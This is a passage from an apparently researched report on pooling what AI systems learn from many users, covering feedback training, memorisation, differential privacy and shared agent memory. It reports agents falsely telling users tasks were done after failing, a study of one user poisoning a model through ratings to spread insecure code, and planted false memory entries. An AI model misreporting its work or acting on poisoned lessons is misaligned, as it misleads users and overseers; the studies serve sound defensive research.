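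Another problem is deciding whether a lesson is true. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with UNO, a method that combines logs from across a system rather than remembering each user separately. A language model turns each user's feedback into short rules and rewrites the original answer to follow them. UNO then groups similar requests and rules. For each group, the model predicts the rules without seeing the feedback, and UNO measures how far the predictions are from what users asked for.

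If the gap is small, UNO trains an adapter to answer such requests directly and tests it before use. If the gap is large, or the adapter fails the test, UNO trains a critic that comments on the model's draft, and the model revises its answer. Each new request goes to the group it most resembles.

The researchers justify this with a bound. Suppose a share α of lessons are good, and good lessons are *r* times as likely as bad ones to have a small gap. Then a lesson with a small gap has at most a 1 / (1 + α*r*) chance of being bad. If half the lessons are good and *r* is 20, that is at most 1 in 11. The researchers assume that good and bad lessons with large gaps look alike, so the gap doesn't help tell them apart. The undocumented setting is in this group. The model wouldn't have guessed it, which makes it useful to other people but hard to distinguish from a mistake. UNO would probably send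 it to a critic.

### Do other users get better answers?

The clearest evidence of pooled learning comes from models that train on some people's conversations and then do better on requests from elsewhere. All four of these projects found such gains:

| Experiment | Feedback from | Test | Before | After | Closest alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, rewrites | Real users | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 20.9 | 35.2 | 34.7, rewriting without the user's comments |
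| Jin and colleagues, rewards | Real users | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 20.9 | 77.9 | 77.0, rewards that ignore personas |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | Real users | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 49.3 | 51.9 | None comparable |
| Wang and colleagues | Simulated users | MemoryBench, short requests with long answers | 74.4 | 77.1 | 74.6, a memory system |
| Li and colleagues | Simulated users | MemoryBench, average | 49.2 | 55.9 | 49.6, the hindsight method |

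Jin and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B, and the other rows are for Qwen3-8B. Both models are far smaller than those behind ChatGPT or Claude. The two MemoryBench scores come from different set-ups, so they aren't comparable.

The last column weakens Jin and colleagues' results as evidence for learning from corrections. Rewriting answers without the users' comments worked almost as well on AlpacaEval, so most of the gain there came from training on people's requests. The comments helped more on WildChat conversations held back from training, where the trained model's answers beat ChatGPT's original ones 52.0% of the time, against 46.3% without the comments and 32.5% before training. Jin and colleagues also found that training on data from 1,268 people produced a better model than training on the same amount of data from 10, which suggests that pooling helps beyond providing more data.

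Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 real conversations, and it improved slightly on all five of the main tests, including mathematics, coding and creative writing. When they used randomly chosen conversations instead of curated ones, its AlpacaEval score still rose, to 50.7, but its score on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval and lost 1.2 on the hard prompts.

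Simulated users probably make learning look easier than it is. Li and colleagues found that 97.0% of the simulated tasks in their MemoryBench training data had relevant, specific and actionable feedback, compared with 50.4% of tasks from real users. When they trained Ministral3-14B on the real feedback, it gained 3.8 points on an instruction-following test but only 1.1 on new requests from real users.

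Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested personalisation by training a model on replies from one simulated user who liked short, casual answers. Judged by that user's preferences, it beat the original model more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions and more than 95% after 200. When the preferences reversed, the model soon adapted. These results don't show that the model would give anyone else better answers, and it would presumably give worse answers to a person who preferred detailed, formal ones.

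Pooled learning can also make per-user memory more useful. In Jin and colleagues' test, giving Llama a summary of a user's preferences before training lowered its overall win rate from 32.5% to 31.3%. After training on many users' rewrites, the same kind of summary raised it from 52.0% to 54.9%, because the model had learned from other users how to use such a summary. A broad rule that allowed only per-user memory would therefore make that memory less useful, at least for a model like this one.

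Wang and colleagues tested the opposite arrangement, in which the model looks up lessons from other users as text and its weights stay the same. On short requests with long answers, even the best version lowered the model's score, from 74.4 to 72.4. The stored rules didn't transfer well to new requests, which fits Patel's doubts about passing on skill through notes.

### When learning from feedback makes a model worse

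Most of these experiments trained a model once, and a few added a second round. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied the effects of training a model every night. Small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 or 1.7 billion weights, worked through simulated tasks by day. A judge then chose which attempts to learn from, and an adapter was trained on them overnight. Kongsilp ran the experiment 127 times, with each run lasting between two weeks and a year.

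In the first set of tests, the model was a personal assistant buying things for a simulated user in an online shop. When the judge knew whether each purchase was right, the model's score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, its score reached 55 by day 7 but fell to 27 by day 14. The score still declined when the model could also read the user's reactions. In five runs of that kind, each a year long, the average score peaked at 52 and ended at 5.

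Kongsilp then tried a separate judge that read only the user's reactions. One version treated politeness as success, giving full marks when a shopper who got nothing thanked the assistant warmly for trying and left. After the first night, the models in three of five runs had mostly stopped buying anything. Each of those runs had learned from one to three such failures.

A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14 but only between 9 and 22 on day 60, even though at least 90% of their lessons were correct. They learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with 20 or more in the runs whose judge knew the outcomes. Kongsilp doesn't know whether learning from so few attempts caused the decline.

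The results were worse when users couldn't check the work. In a customer-service simulation, customers couldn't see the database where the agent made its changes, and they often thanked it sincerely after it had failed. The judge classified their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures. The larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% over 30 days. Since one agent served 30 simulated customers a day, some customers' thanks led to worse service for others. Learning only from verified successes didn't solve the problem. About three quarters of those lessons came from airline tasks, and the larger model got better at airline tasks but worse at retail and telecom tasks. Its overall success rate fell to 13%. Kongsilp ran only three trials of each arrangement.

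Across 97 of the two-week shopping runs, models that learned from a larger share of failures ended with lower scores (rank correlation −0.81). Part of this correlation is circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from. The first nights are better evidence: in seven of the 20 runs with a separate judge, the model learned from a failure on the first night, and six of those seven runs ended with scores of 3 or below.

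These models were tiny and had few lessons, so one bad example counted for much more than it would in a large developer's training data. Feedback that users can't verify would be a problem at any scale. The Lyon programmer could see whether the connections stopped dropping, but someone who thanks a model for tax advice may not learn for a year whether the advice was right. Filtering helps with the more obvious errors. Jin and colleagues' rewrites improved the score on WildChat conversations by 23.4 points with filtering, but by only 2.5 without it.

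## How much of what one user says can reach others through a new model?

If the developer does train on the Lyon conversation, the successor model might pick up a specific fact or piece of text, such as the name of the missing setting or of the unreleased product. It might also pick up a skill, such as checking a library's settings before suggesting a longer timeout, or a general habit, such as a formal tone or a readiness to agree with the user. Training passes on some of these better than others.

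The experiments in the previous section mostly measured skills and habits. Models that trained on some people's conversations gave strangers better answers, but a higher score doesn't show whether any particular fact reached them too. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested facts and habits separately. It studied whether one ill-intentioned user could change a small open model for everyone just by rating its answers. The researchers mixed that user's ratings with ordinary ones before training.

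One user could spread a bad coding habit more easily than invented facts. When the user supplied 200 of 2,000 ratings and rewarded code that skipped a security check, the model skipped the check in 60% of its solutions to open-ended coding problems. Invented facts did not spread this way at that volume, and even when the user supplied half of 10,000 ratings, the facts appeared in only 16% of the model's answers to open questions. The researchers think it is easier to make a model more likely to do something it can already do than to teach it something that contradicts what it has already learned.

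Still, when given a choice between the truth and an invented fact, the model picked the invention up to 65% of the time, compared with 5% before training. So a model can learn something from a user but hardly ever mention it unless a question brings it up.

### Why shared lessons last

A simplified calculation shows why training favours what many conversations have in common. Each conversation pushes the weights in some direction. Write the push from conversation *i* as

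*gᵢ* = *s* + *eᵢ*

where *s* is the part that all the conversations share, such as a push towards shorter answers, and *eᵢ* is peculiar to one of them. After *n* conversations, the total push is

*n* × *s* + (*e₁* + *e₂* + … + *eₙ*)

If the peculiar parts point in unrelated directions, their sum grows only with the square root of the number of conversations. After 10,000 conversations, the shared part is 10,000 times as large as it was after one, but the sum of the peculiar parts is only about 100 times as large. If many people even slightly reward answers that agree with them, the next model will tend to agree more with everyone. The name of the Lyon programmer's product gets only one small push because it comes from a single conversation.

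Models can also store only a limited amount of detail. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that language models can store about 3.6 bits of information per weight, based on training hundreds of models with up to 1.5 billion weights. The models memorised individual texts until they reached that capacity, then began to replace those details with patterns that applied to many texts. The paper gives a modern example of a model with 8 billion weights trained on about 7 terabytes of text. If the estimate holds at that size, the model could store 3.6 gigabytes, or roughly one part in 2,000 of its training text. A short round of further training on a small set of chats may be different, because the whole set might fit.

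However, a lone user can have a lasting effect by repeating the same thing. Hillel and colleagues found that the number of ratings from the ill-intentioned user mattered more than their share of the total. When that user's 100 ratings were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose a false news item over the truth 73% of the time, compared with 34% before training. The researchers suggest that the ordinary ratings did little to counteract the user's consistent ones because they pushed the model in unrelated directions. Collecting more data from other people may therefore be a weak defence against this kind of repetition.

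### Memorisation

Sometimes a model does keep a detail that only one person supplied. Morris and colleagues count a text *x* as memorised to the extent that the trained model predicts it better than a reference model, which stands for general knowledge of language:

memorised bits = log₂ *p*(*x* | trained model) − log₂ *p*(*x* | reference model)

If the trained model predicts a piece of text no better than the reference model does, it has memorised none of it. For a random ten-digit phone number, the reference model can only guess, with a 1 in 10 billion chance of being right, so the number contains about 33 bits of information. If the trained model gives the number a probability of one half, it has memorised about 32 of those bits. A model that correctly answers a sum from its training data may have memorised nothing, because a model that knows arithmetic could work out the answer without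 having seen it.

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences, and warns that each estimate is an average for particular models, datasets and extraction methods. Repetition makes memorisation more likely but isn't always necessary. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports on 1,767 passages that an open model called Comma copied from its training data without being given a prompt. Of these, 40% began with text that occurred at least 100 times in the data, and 18% began with text that occurred only once.

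The most direct evidence about private details comes from Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned four small models on 75,000 ordinary examples, plus 800 email addresses and phone numbers that each appeared between one and 50 times. They then gave each model the text that had come before a private detail and checked whether it completed the detail correctly. These are the shares they recovered:

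| Model | Seen once | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times | 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 16.4% | 64.4% | 94.7% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.8% | 46.9% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 7.7% | 61.7% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.3% | 45.8% |

Each column used different details, so the researchers also varied how often the same 50 details appeared in Gemma-2-2B's training data. The model leaked none of them after one appearance, 36% after five and 98% after 50, so repetition itself caused the increase.

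A detail can leak even if it appears only once in the training data. In a second set of runs with different training settings, Gemma-3-1B leaked an average of 30% of the details that appeared once, although the result varied a lot between runs. The other three models leaked between 0.3% and 7.4%. Developers can't easily tell in advance which details will leak. Noor and colleagues tried three standard measures of memorisation, and the best ranked a leaked detail above an unleaked one only 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

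Other studies suggest the danger is smaller. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found that models were highly resistant to extraction after fine-tuning with LoRA, a method of training adapters. Noor and colleagues used LoRA too, so the method alone doesn't prevent leaks. But their attacker knew the exact words that came before each private detail, which makes extraction much easier than asking a model to produce text from nothing. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that frequency alone doesn't determine what a model memorises. Models memorised personal details in document headers, which were among the most frequent text in the data, only when each training step was about ten times larger than usual. In models with 8 to 12 billion weights, fine-tuning didn't consistently increase the number of personal details the researchers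 could extract.

The risk is probably lower with chats than in these experiments. Noor and colleagues trained their models to produce the private detail as the answer, whereas the methods in the previous section train a model on its own replies and use the person's messages mainly as context or hints. A phone number is therefore most exposed when the reply repeats it, for example in the signature of a drafted email. Removing duplicate text and masking personal details also help, but neither would reliably catch the same unusual product name in 50 differently worded conversations. If the Lyon programmer asks for help with the product every day for two months, its name appears many times rather than once.

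### Hiding one user in the crowd

Masking depends on recognising what is private. Differential privacy takes another approach, which is to limit how much anyone's data can affect the result, whatever the data contain. Vadhan (2017), in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, gives the standard definition for a dataset in which each row belongs to one person. In the user-level version, a row contains everything that one user contributed. Let *D* and *D′* be two collections of data that are the same except that one of them lacks a single user's data. A training method *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set *T* of possible outcomes,

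Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *T*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *T*] + δ

Here e is about 2.718. The same must hold with *D* and *D′* swapped, so adding or removing one user's data can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small δ. Vadhan interprets δ as an upper limit on the chance of a catastrophic failure, such as publishing the entire dataset, and says it must be negligible.

Suppose ε = 1 and a rival asks the new model about the Lyon programmer's product. Without training on the programmer's conversations, the model might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing the product's name by guessing it. Training on them could raise that chance to at most 2.7 in 1,000, plus δ. For more likely outcomes, it also matters that the chance of the outcome *not* happening can shrink only so far. An outcome with a 50% chance could rise to at most about 82%, because the 50% chance of it not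 happening can fall only to 50% / 2.718, or 18%.

The protection is weaker for a group. If three colleagues discuss the same product, removing each person's data in turn can change the probability by another factor of e^ε. For *k* users the factor is e^(*k*ε), and the δ term grows to δ × (1 + e^ε + … + e^((*k*−1)ε)). With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, the 1 in 1,000 chance could rise to about 20 in 1,000 for three colleagues and 148 in 1,000 for five. For seven, the formula gives 1,097 in 1,000, which is more than 100%, so it no longer limits the probability.

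A common way to train with differential privacy is to cap the size of the push from each example and then add random noise to the total. In the notation above, the noise hides a single *eᵢ*, while *n* × *s* stands out more clearly as *n* grows. Noor and colleagues tried this with ε = 5 and recovered none of the private details from any of the four models, even after 50 appearances. When they capped the pushes without adding noise, Llama's recovery rate after ten appearances fell from 64% to 2%, but they still recovered every detail that had appeared 50 times.

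That result is stronger than the formal guarantee. Noor and colleagues protected single examples, not users, and at ε = 5 the guarantee allows one example to change a probability by a factor of up to 148. For a detail in 50 examples, the limit is e^250, so the guarantee provides no meaningful protection. The noise defeated the attacks they tried, but another attack might work.

It also made the models less useful. Gemma-2-2B's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 86.5% to 73.8%, and Llama's fell from 78.8% to 47.4%. *DP-SelFT* (2026) likewise says that fine-tuning with differential privacy commonly makes models substantially less useful.

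### Learning from people without exposing them

Differential privacy doesn't stop a developer from learning what people have in common. Vadhan's simplest example is a survey technique from the 1960s. Suppose a company asks a million users whether they prefer short answers, and each user's device reports the truth with 55% probability and the opposite otherwise. Any one report is little better than a coin toss. The true answer changes the probability of a given report by a factor of at most 0.55 / 0.45, or 1.22, so ε is about 0.2.

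The company can still estimate the share of all users who prefer short answers. If the true share is 60%, about 51% of the reports should be yes, since 0.45 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.51. Reversing this calculation usually gives an estimate within one percentage point of the true share. The company can then make the next model's answers shorter for everyone, including people who never took part.

If users trust the company with their true answers, it needs to add noise only to the final count. For a given ε, that noise gets smaller relative to the number of people as more people answer. Training a language model is much harder than counting answers, but the companies with the most users, which also have the most experience to pool, should be able to hide each user with the least loss in model quality.

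Dwork (2011) makes the same point with a parable. A study shows that smoking causes cancer, and the insurance premiums of a smoker, Mary, go up. They would have gone up even if her data had not been in the study, so the harm came from the finding and not from her taking part. The finding also helps Mary, because she joins a programme to stop smoking. Nissim, Steinke and colleagues (2018) write in *Differential Privacy* that the guarantee essentially protects people's information as if the analysis had never used it.

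Privacy is therefore compatible with pooling. With a strong user-level guarantee, the shared weights *w* would hardly depend on what any one user told the system, but they could still depend heavily on what all users told it together. Such a model might keep the Lyon programmer's product secret and still recommend the library setting in Osaka, if enough other programmers had also found it. A lesson that only the Lyon programmer knew would be lost along with the secret, because the training method limits the influence of anything that comes from a single user, whether or not it is private.

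The protections that OpenAI and Anthropic describe for chats, such as removing identifying details, don't limit how much one person's conversations can change a model's weights, so they don't amount to differential privacy. It is unclear whether any large developer trains on chats with a user-level differential privacy guarantee.

Nissim and colleagues report that Google, Apple and Uber had used differential privacy by 2018, and *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) cites research from 2024 and 2025 on training with user-level guarantees. VaultGemma, a model from Google's Gemma family in the table above, was trained from scratch with differential privacy. According to Noor and colleagues, its guarantee covers individual sequences in the original training data, but not whole users. The guarantee also doesn't extend to anything the model learns later, so VaultGemma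 could still reveal 46% of the details repeated 50 times in fine-tuning.

### Leaks from stored data

Private details that appear in public don't necessarily come from a model's weights. In early 2021, the South Korean chatbot Lee Luda gave out the names, addresses and bank account numbers of people who had used another app from the same company, Scatter Lab (Kim, 2021, The Korea Times). They had submitted their private conversations from the messaging service KakaoTalk to get dating advice.

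South Korea's privacy regulator found that Scatter Lab had trained Lee Luda on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*. The company had not tried to delete or encrypt names, mobile numbers or addresses. Its terms had mentioned "New Service Development", but the regulator ruled that this wasn't explicit consent, and fined the company 103.3 million won (about $92,900) for this and other violations. A Seoul court gave its judgment in a subsequent class action in June 2025, and Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* lists the case as under appeal.

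The chatbot Lee Luda chose its replies from a database of 100 million real messages written by women in their twenties. If one of those messages contained an address, Lee Luda could send it to a stranger word for word without having learned it, so this probably isn't a clear case of memorisation. The database worked more like the shared store *s* than the weights *w*. Separately from the chatbot, Scatter Lab exposed users by posting files on GitHub that included 1,431 messages with 22 first names and 34 locations.

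In another example, OpenAI's agents posted ChatGPT users' images online. OpenAI disclosed 53 of them in September 2026. *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported that the images came from OpenAI's internal training and testing systems. They therefore leaked from stored data, not from a model's learned weights.

Both companies held the data to train or test models, so pooling through retraining creates a risk of leaks even if the finished model memorises nothing. Differential privacy in training wouldn't have prevented either leak, but deleting the stored conversations sooner would have reduced the damage.

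### Deleting a conversation before and after training

Deleting a memory entry is fairly simple. If the Lyon programmer deletes the note about the library setting, the system removes it from *m(u)*, and later replies to the programmer no longer depend on it. Replies to other users don't change, because they never depended on the note. The main complication is that the system may still hold the chat the note came from, in which case the programmer has to delete that too.

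Deleting a conversation after a model has trained on it doesn't undo its effect on the model. By then, the conversation has contributed to a vast number of tiny adjustments to *w*, mixed with those from everyone else's conversations. Under Anthropic's terms, a user who turns training off keeps stored chats out of later training runs but not out of models already trained.

To remove the conversation's influence exactly, the developer would have to go back to a checkpoint from before the conversation was used and repeat the training without it. No company is likely to do that for one person. Leaving the conversation out of the next model's training is easier, so the Osaka programmer might keep getting answers that depend on it until that model replaces the current one.

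Some influence could survive even then. If the successor starts from the old model's weights, it inherits the adjustments. If it learns from synthetic data the old model wrote, it may learn the same lesson from new text no longer connected to the Lyon programmer.

Removing names can also make withdrawal harder. According to Constantin, OpenAI says it can't link the 53 images to accounts. That protects the owners from anyone who looks through the files, but it presumably also means OpenAI couldn't find an image if its owner asked to withdraw it.

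Publication makes deletion harder still. Nissim and colleagues give the example of AOL, which released the search histories of 650,000 users in 2006 without their names. The New York Times soon identified one of them, and AOL took the data down, but copies were still online more than a decade later. A developer that publishes a model's weights would have the same problem, because it can't delete copies that others have downloaded.

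A strong user-level guarantee would leave little to withdraw, because the developer would have been almost as likely to produce the same model if the user had never taken part. But this applies only to what the user alone contributed. If 500 other programmers have reported the missing setting, the next model will probably recommend it whether or not the Lyon programmer's conversation is in the data. A right to withdraw lets people take back their own share of what a model learns, but it would reverse the pooling only if most of the people who taught the model the same thing also withdrew.

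## How does a live memory shared by all users work differently?

A shared store holds notes, solved cases or *skills*, which are written procedures for a kind of task. A developer can delete one programmer's lesson from the store as easily as a line of text, but can't pick the same lesson out of a model's weights.

### From one copy's note to another copy's action

GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, has a memory of this kind for each code repository. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) gives an example in which a Copilot agent (a model that carries out a task with software tools) reviews an experienced developer's changes and finds the same version number in three files. It then uses a storage tool to save an entry with four parts: a subject, the fact that the three numbers must match, the lines of code that support this, and a reason for remembering it.

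When an agent next starts work in that repository, the system copies the most recent entries into its context. The agent's instructions are to check the cited lines before relying on an entry. If a newcomer then changes the number in only one file, the agent points out the other two.

Copying in the latest entries works only for a small store. Larger ones need a search step, which often uses an embedding model. This turns each entry into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and does the same for the new request. The search returns the entries closest to the request. In the notation used earlier, a reply then depends on

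reply to *v* = *f*(*w*, *R*(*s*, *c*), *m(v)*, *c*)

where *R*(*s*, *c*) is the handful of entries the search picks from the store *s* for conversation *c*. The weights affect every reply, but an entry has no effect on a conversation unless the search returns it. If the entry from Lyon is about dropped connections and the Osaka programmer complains of slow downloads, the search may miss it.

The second copy also has to look at the right time. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) tested agents that depended on a partner's entries. All of them checked the store at the start, when it was still empty. When their instructions included a sentence about checking again, 99 of 100 agents running GPT-6 Astra did so after their partner had written something, and all 99 read the entry. Without that sentence, none checked again, including the 29 whose partners had written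 something. When each agent had a private store, no pair succeeded together.

### Products

Most of the products share entries only among people who already work together. In Copilot Memory, which is in public preview, entries about a repository can come only from the work of people allowed to change its code. Anyone who uses Copilot Memory in that repository can benefit from these entries, but GitHub says they have no effect in other repositories. GitHub's *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Pro, Pro+ users* (2026) announced a separate memory that holds one user's preferences, such as a favoured style for describing changes, and doesn't affect colleagues.

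Claude Tag, which is in public beta, works in a company's chat channels. Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers* explains that Claude Tag shares notes from public channels across the whole workspace and keeps notes from a private channel in that channel. It doesn't attach notes to individuals. For companies that build their own agents, Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes stores that several agents can use at once. A company might give every agent read-only access to one store, and give each user another store that agents can write to.

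Two services are open to strangers. Stack Overflow (2026), the question-and-answer site for programmers, launched a beta for agents in June. An agent searches it before attempting a problem and, if it finds nothing, can post its own solution afterwards. One type of post is for undocumented behaviour, which would suit the library setting. The service instructs agents to show each draft to the person in charge before publishing it. Agents that later try the solution report whether it worked. Mozilla.ai's *cq exchange* also has a public store that any agent can search, but so far only Mozilla.ai can add to it.

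None of these products is designed to let any user's copy write, without review, to a store that every other user's copy reads. A per-user memory rule would most clearly apply to that arrangement. Read strictly, the rule would also forbid Copilot's repository entries, because they carry one colleague's experience to another.

GitHub compared Copilot with and without memory among real developers, who merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. Positive feedback on code reviews rose from 75% to 77%. These results don't isolate the benefit of sharing, since some of the useful memory entries may have come from the same developer's earlier work.

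### Prototypes that pool experience across users

ShareMem, a research prototype, provides the comparison GitHub's test lacks. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides what an agent remembers into procedures and preferences. A procedure describes how to do a task and which of the user's preferences to look up. Agents share procedures, but each agent can look up preferences only in its own user's memory. For example, a procedure for writing a program might include a step for checking how the user likes to name things, without including anyone's naming style.

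After a task, a language model edits the user's own collection of procedures, leaving out personal details. A second step decides whether to make a corresponding change to the shared collection. For each new task, the agent gets at most five procedures, chosen from both collections together. The researchers tested four models, and these are the scores for Qwen 3.6-27B:

| Test | No memory | Own memory | Own memory and shared procedures | Other users' preferences added |
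|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps on websites | 36.9 | 43.1 | 47.2 | Not tested |
| Personal services, such as deliveries and travel | 7.0 | 26.9 | 29.1 | 25.9 |
| Coding over many sessions | 2.6 | 66.4 | 69.3 | 67.4 |

Sharing procedures raised all four models' scores on all three tests, by 0.2 to 4.1 points, but a user's own memory helped much more on the two tests that involved preferences. Adding other people's preferences lowered every model's average score. The website test favours sharing because the researchers removed the user's own experience of the site. Hu and colleagues found that sharing helps most when a user has little relevant experience, as the Osaka programmer did.

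In UNO, by contrast, looking up rules from other users' feedback lowered a model's score on writing tasks. This may be because steps for using a website transfer better as text than advice on how to write.

*SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shares skills instead of short notes. The prototype, built at Alibaba, collects records of users' sessions during the day and groups them by the skill each session used. At night, a model compares the successes with the failures and rewrites the skill or creates a new one. The system then runs the old and new versions on tasks from that day, and the model judges whether the new one is better. If it is, every user gets it the next morning, without human review.

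Over six days with eight simulated users, scores rose from 54.0% to 60.3% on social tasks, from 22.7% to 34.5% on search, from 11.6% to 21.8% on creative work and from 24.0% to 32.0% on safety tasks. The experiment had no comparison group whose skills improved only from their own sessions, so it doesn't show how much pooling contributed. The users also worked from the same benchmark, so some of the improvement may come from practising similar tasks.

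The main advantage of pooling may be speed. In *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026), a single agent needed 500 questions to reach a success rate of 62%. Ten agents with a shared memory reached the same rate after 50 questions each, the same total divided among them. This is a small version of Patel's picture of copies that merge what they learn, and it required no change to the weights.

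### Exact notes and general skills

A shared memory keeps the exact name of the library setting after one conversation, whereas training mostly passes on what many conversations have in common.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, a benchmark published in July 2026, compares ways of updating a model in stages. Two of the methods, GEPA and ACE, don't change the model's weights. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the model's standing instructions, and ACE maintains a playbook by adding, keeping or dropping entries. SDFT, one of the methods that do change the weights, uses *distillation*, training the model on new material while pulling its answers towards those of its previous version.

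In one test, Qwen3-8B had to learn to use software tools, then to answer finance questions, then biology questions. GEPA raised the finance score by almost 40% during the second stage, but nearly all of that gain was gone after the biology stage. ACE's scores also fell, though they were slightly steadier. SDFT finished with all three scores at or above where they had started.

In another test, the model used company filings from 2015 to 2020 to predict whether share prices would rise. It had to find weak patterns that would hold in later years. Its accuracy on future years rose to about 62% with SDFT but fell with the two methods that rewrite text.

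Distillation did badly when facts changed. The researchers took facts from successive monthly versions of Wikipedia and scored answers from 0 to 1. GEPA learned the changed facts best, reaching 0.24, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT, a distillation method, learned the changes poorly, and its score on unchanged facts halved from about 0.30 to 0.15.

These results only partly apply to a shared store. GEPA and ACE put their accumulated lessons into the context for every task, so a lesson about biology can crowd out or replace one about finance. A searchable store can keep both and retrieve only the relevant one. Nearly all the tests also used one small model. Still, the results suggest that retraining is better for pooling broad skills and that written text is quicker for passing on a new fact, such as the library setting.

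### Reading and undoing what the system has learned

People can read a memory store directly. A user can ask Claude Tag to list everything it has saved about a channel, and Anthropic's log for Managed Agents records which agent and session wrote each entry. Nobody can find the sentence about the library setting in a model's weights, so developers have to ask the model questions and infer from its answers what it has learned.

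Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tries to measure this difference. The paper divides an agent that keeps changing into five layers: its original training, its later alignment training, a written description of its own character, its memory, and any updates to its weights while it is in use. Each layer gets a score for how hard it is to govern:

load = (rate of change × effect on behaviour × (1 − reversibility)) / (observability + 0.05)

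Tallam scores each quantity from 0 to 1. Memory gets 0.55 for observability, because people can read an entry but can't tell how strongly it will affect later decisions, while weights get 0.15. Memory is also easier to reverse, at 0.35 against 0.10 for weights. Memory changes more often, but weights updated in use still get the higher load, 0.90 against 0.61.

Tallam's values are illustrative, not measured, and the ranking depends on them. If the weights changed half as often as Tallam assumes, their load would fall to 0.45, below memory's. The two layers that a developer trains before release both have loads under 0.1, mainly because they rarely change. On these numbers, a live store would need far more oversight than periodic retraining, even though each change to the store is easier to see and undo.

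Deleting an entry removes it exactly, but its effects may remain. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how a mistake can survive deletion. An agent follows a faulty rule from its memory, and the system stores a record of what the agent did. Later, the agent draws lessons from that record and writes the same faulty rule again. Deleting the first rule leaves the record and the second rule in place.

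The researchers' remedy is for agents to keep the records but write new guidance for each task and discard it afterwards. In all nine combinations of model and benchmark, agents that did this outperformed agents that kept a store of rules. The evidence that errors reproduce this way is weaker, because it consists of associations between earlier and later rules.

Tallam found a similar effect in a small experiment with an agent running on GPT-4.1 mini. The agent was first described as careful and thorough. Tallam replaced this with a description that favoured quick decisions, let the agent save memories of users who praised speed, and then restored the original description. Another model rated the agent's decisiveness on a scale from 1 to 7, giving it 2.0 before the change, 7.0 after it and 5.4 after the restoration. The saved memories had preserved about two thirds of the shift (3.4 of 5.0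 points). The experiment used only five tasks and one agent's memory, but a shared memory could likewise preserve the effects of a bad instruction for every user.

### Entries that outlive their usefulness

A lesson in a store can last longer than one in the weights, because a replacement model can read the same entries from its first day. A developer can also train a model on an entry later. Stack Overflow promotes its service to AI developers partly as a source of fine-tuning data, so the library setting could reach Osaka first as a post and later through a new model.

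Durability becomes a problem when the world changes. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave six models tasks such as adding an event to a calendar, then changed how the tools worked without announcing it. In one case, they renamed the calendar's participant field from "attendees" to "guests". Agents with earlier experience often kept using the old name, even when they had the tool's current description. The calendar accepted the request and saved an event with no participants.

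In the tests with incomplete documentation, agents succeeded 63% of the time with no experience and 100% with up-to-date experience. With out-of-date experience they succeeded 23% of the time, and in 92% of the failures they told the user the task was done. Xu and colleagues found the same problem whether the experience was in the conversation, memory files, retrieved notes or skills. If the library's makers rename the setting, the Osaka programmer could be worse off with the note from Lyon than without it.

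Copilot has two defences. It deletes entries that go unused for 28 days, and before it uses an entry, it checks the code that the entry cites. This check works well for facts about a repository, because the code is there to check, but for an undocumented setting in someone else's library there may be nothing to check the entry against.

### How one bad entry spreads

*Hippo* (2026) describes one bad lesson that caused repeated failures. An agent had to find code repositories with more than 100 stars, and the expected answer was that there weren't any. The part of the system that wrote lessons had access to this answer, so it wrote a lesson to reply "N/A" if no repository passed the threshold, without explaining how to check. The agent retrieved this lesson for three related tasks and answered "N/A" each time, although the right repositories existed. It failed all eight attempts at each task.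 After the researchers changed how the system wrote lessons, the new lesson was to sort the repositories by stars and check the numbers. The agent then succeeded in every attempt.

Even careful selection lets some errors in. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that agents did worse as soon as they stored their own imperfect work instead of correct examples, because they imitated the errors in later tasks.

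People can also plant false entries. GitHub tested this by adding entries that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. Its agents consistently noticed the contradictions and corrected the entries. A false claim with nothing to check it against would presumably be harder to catch.

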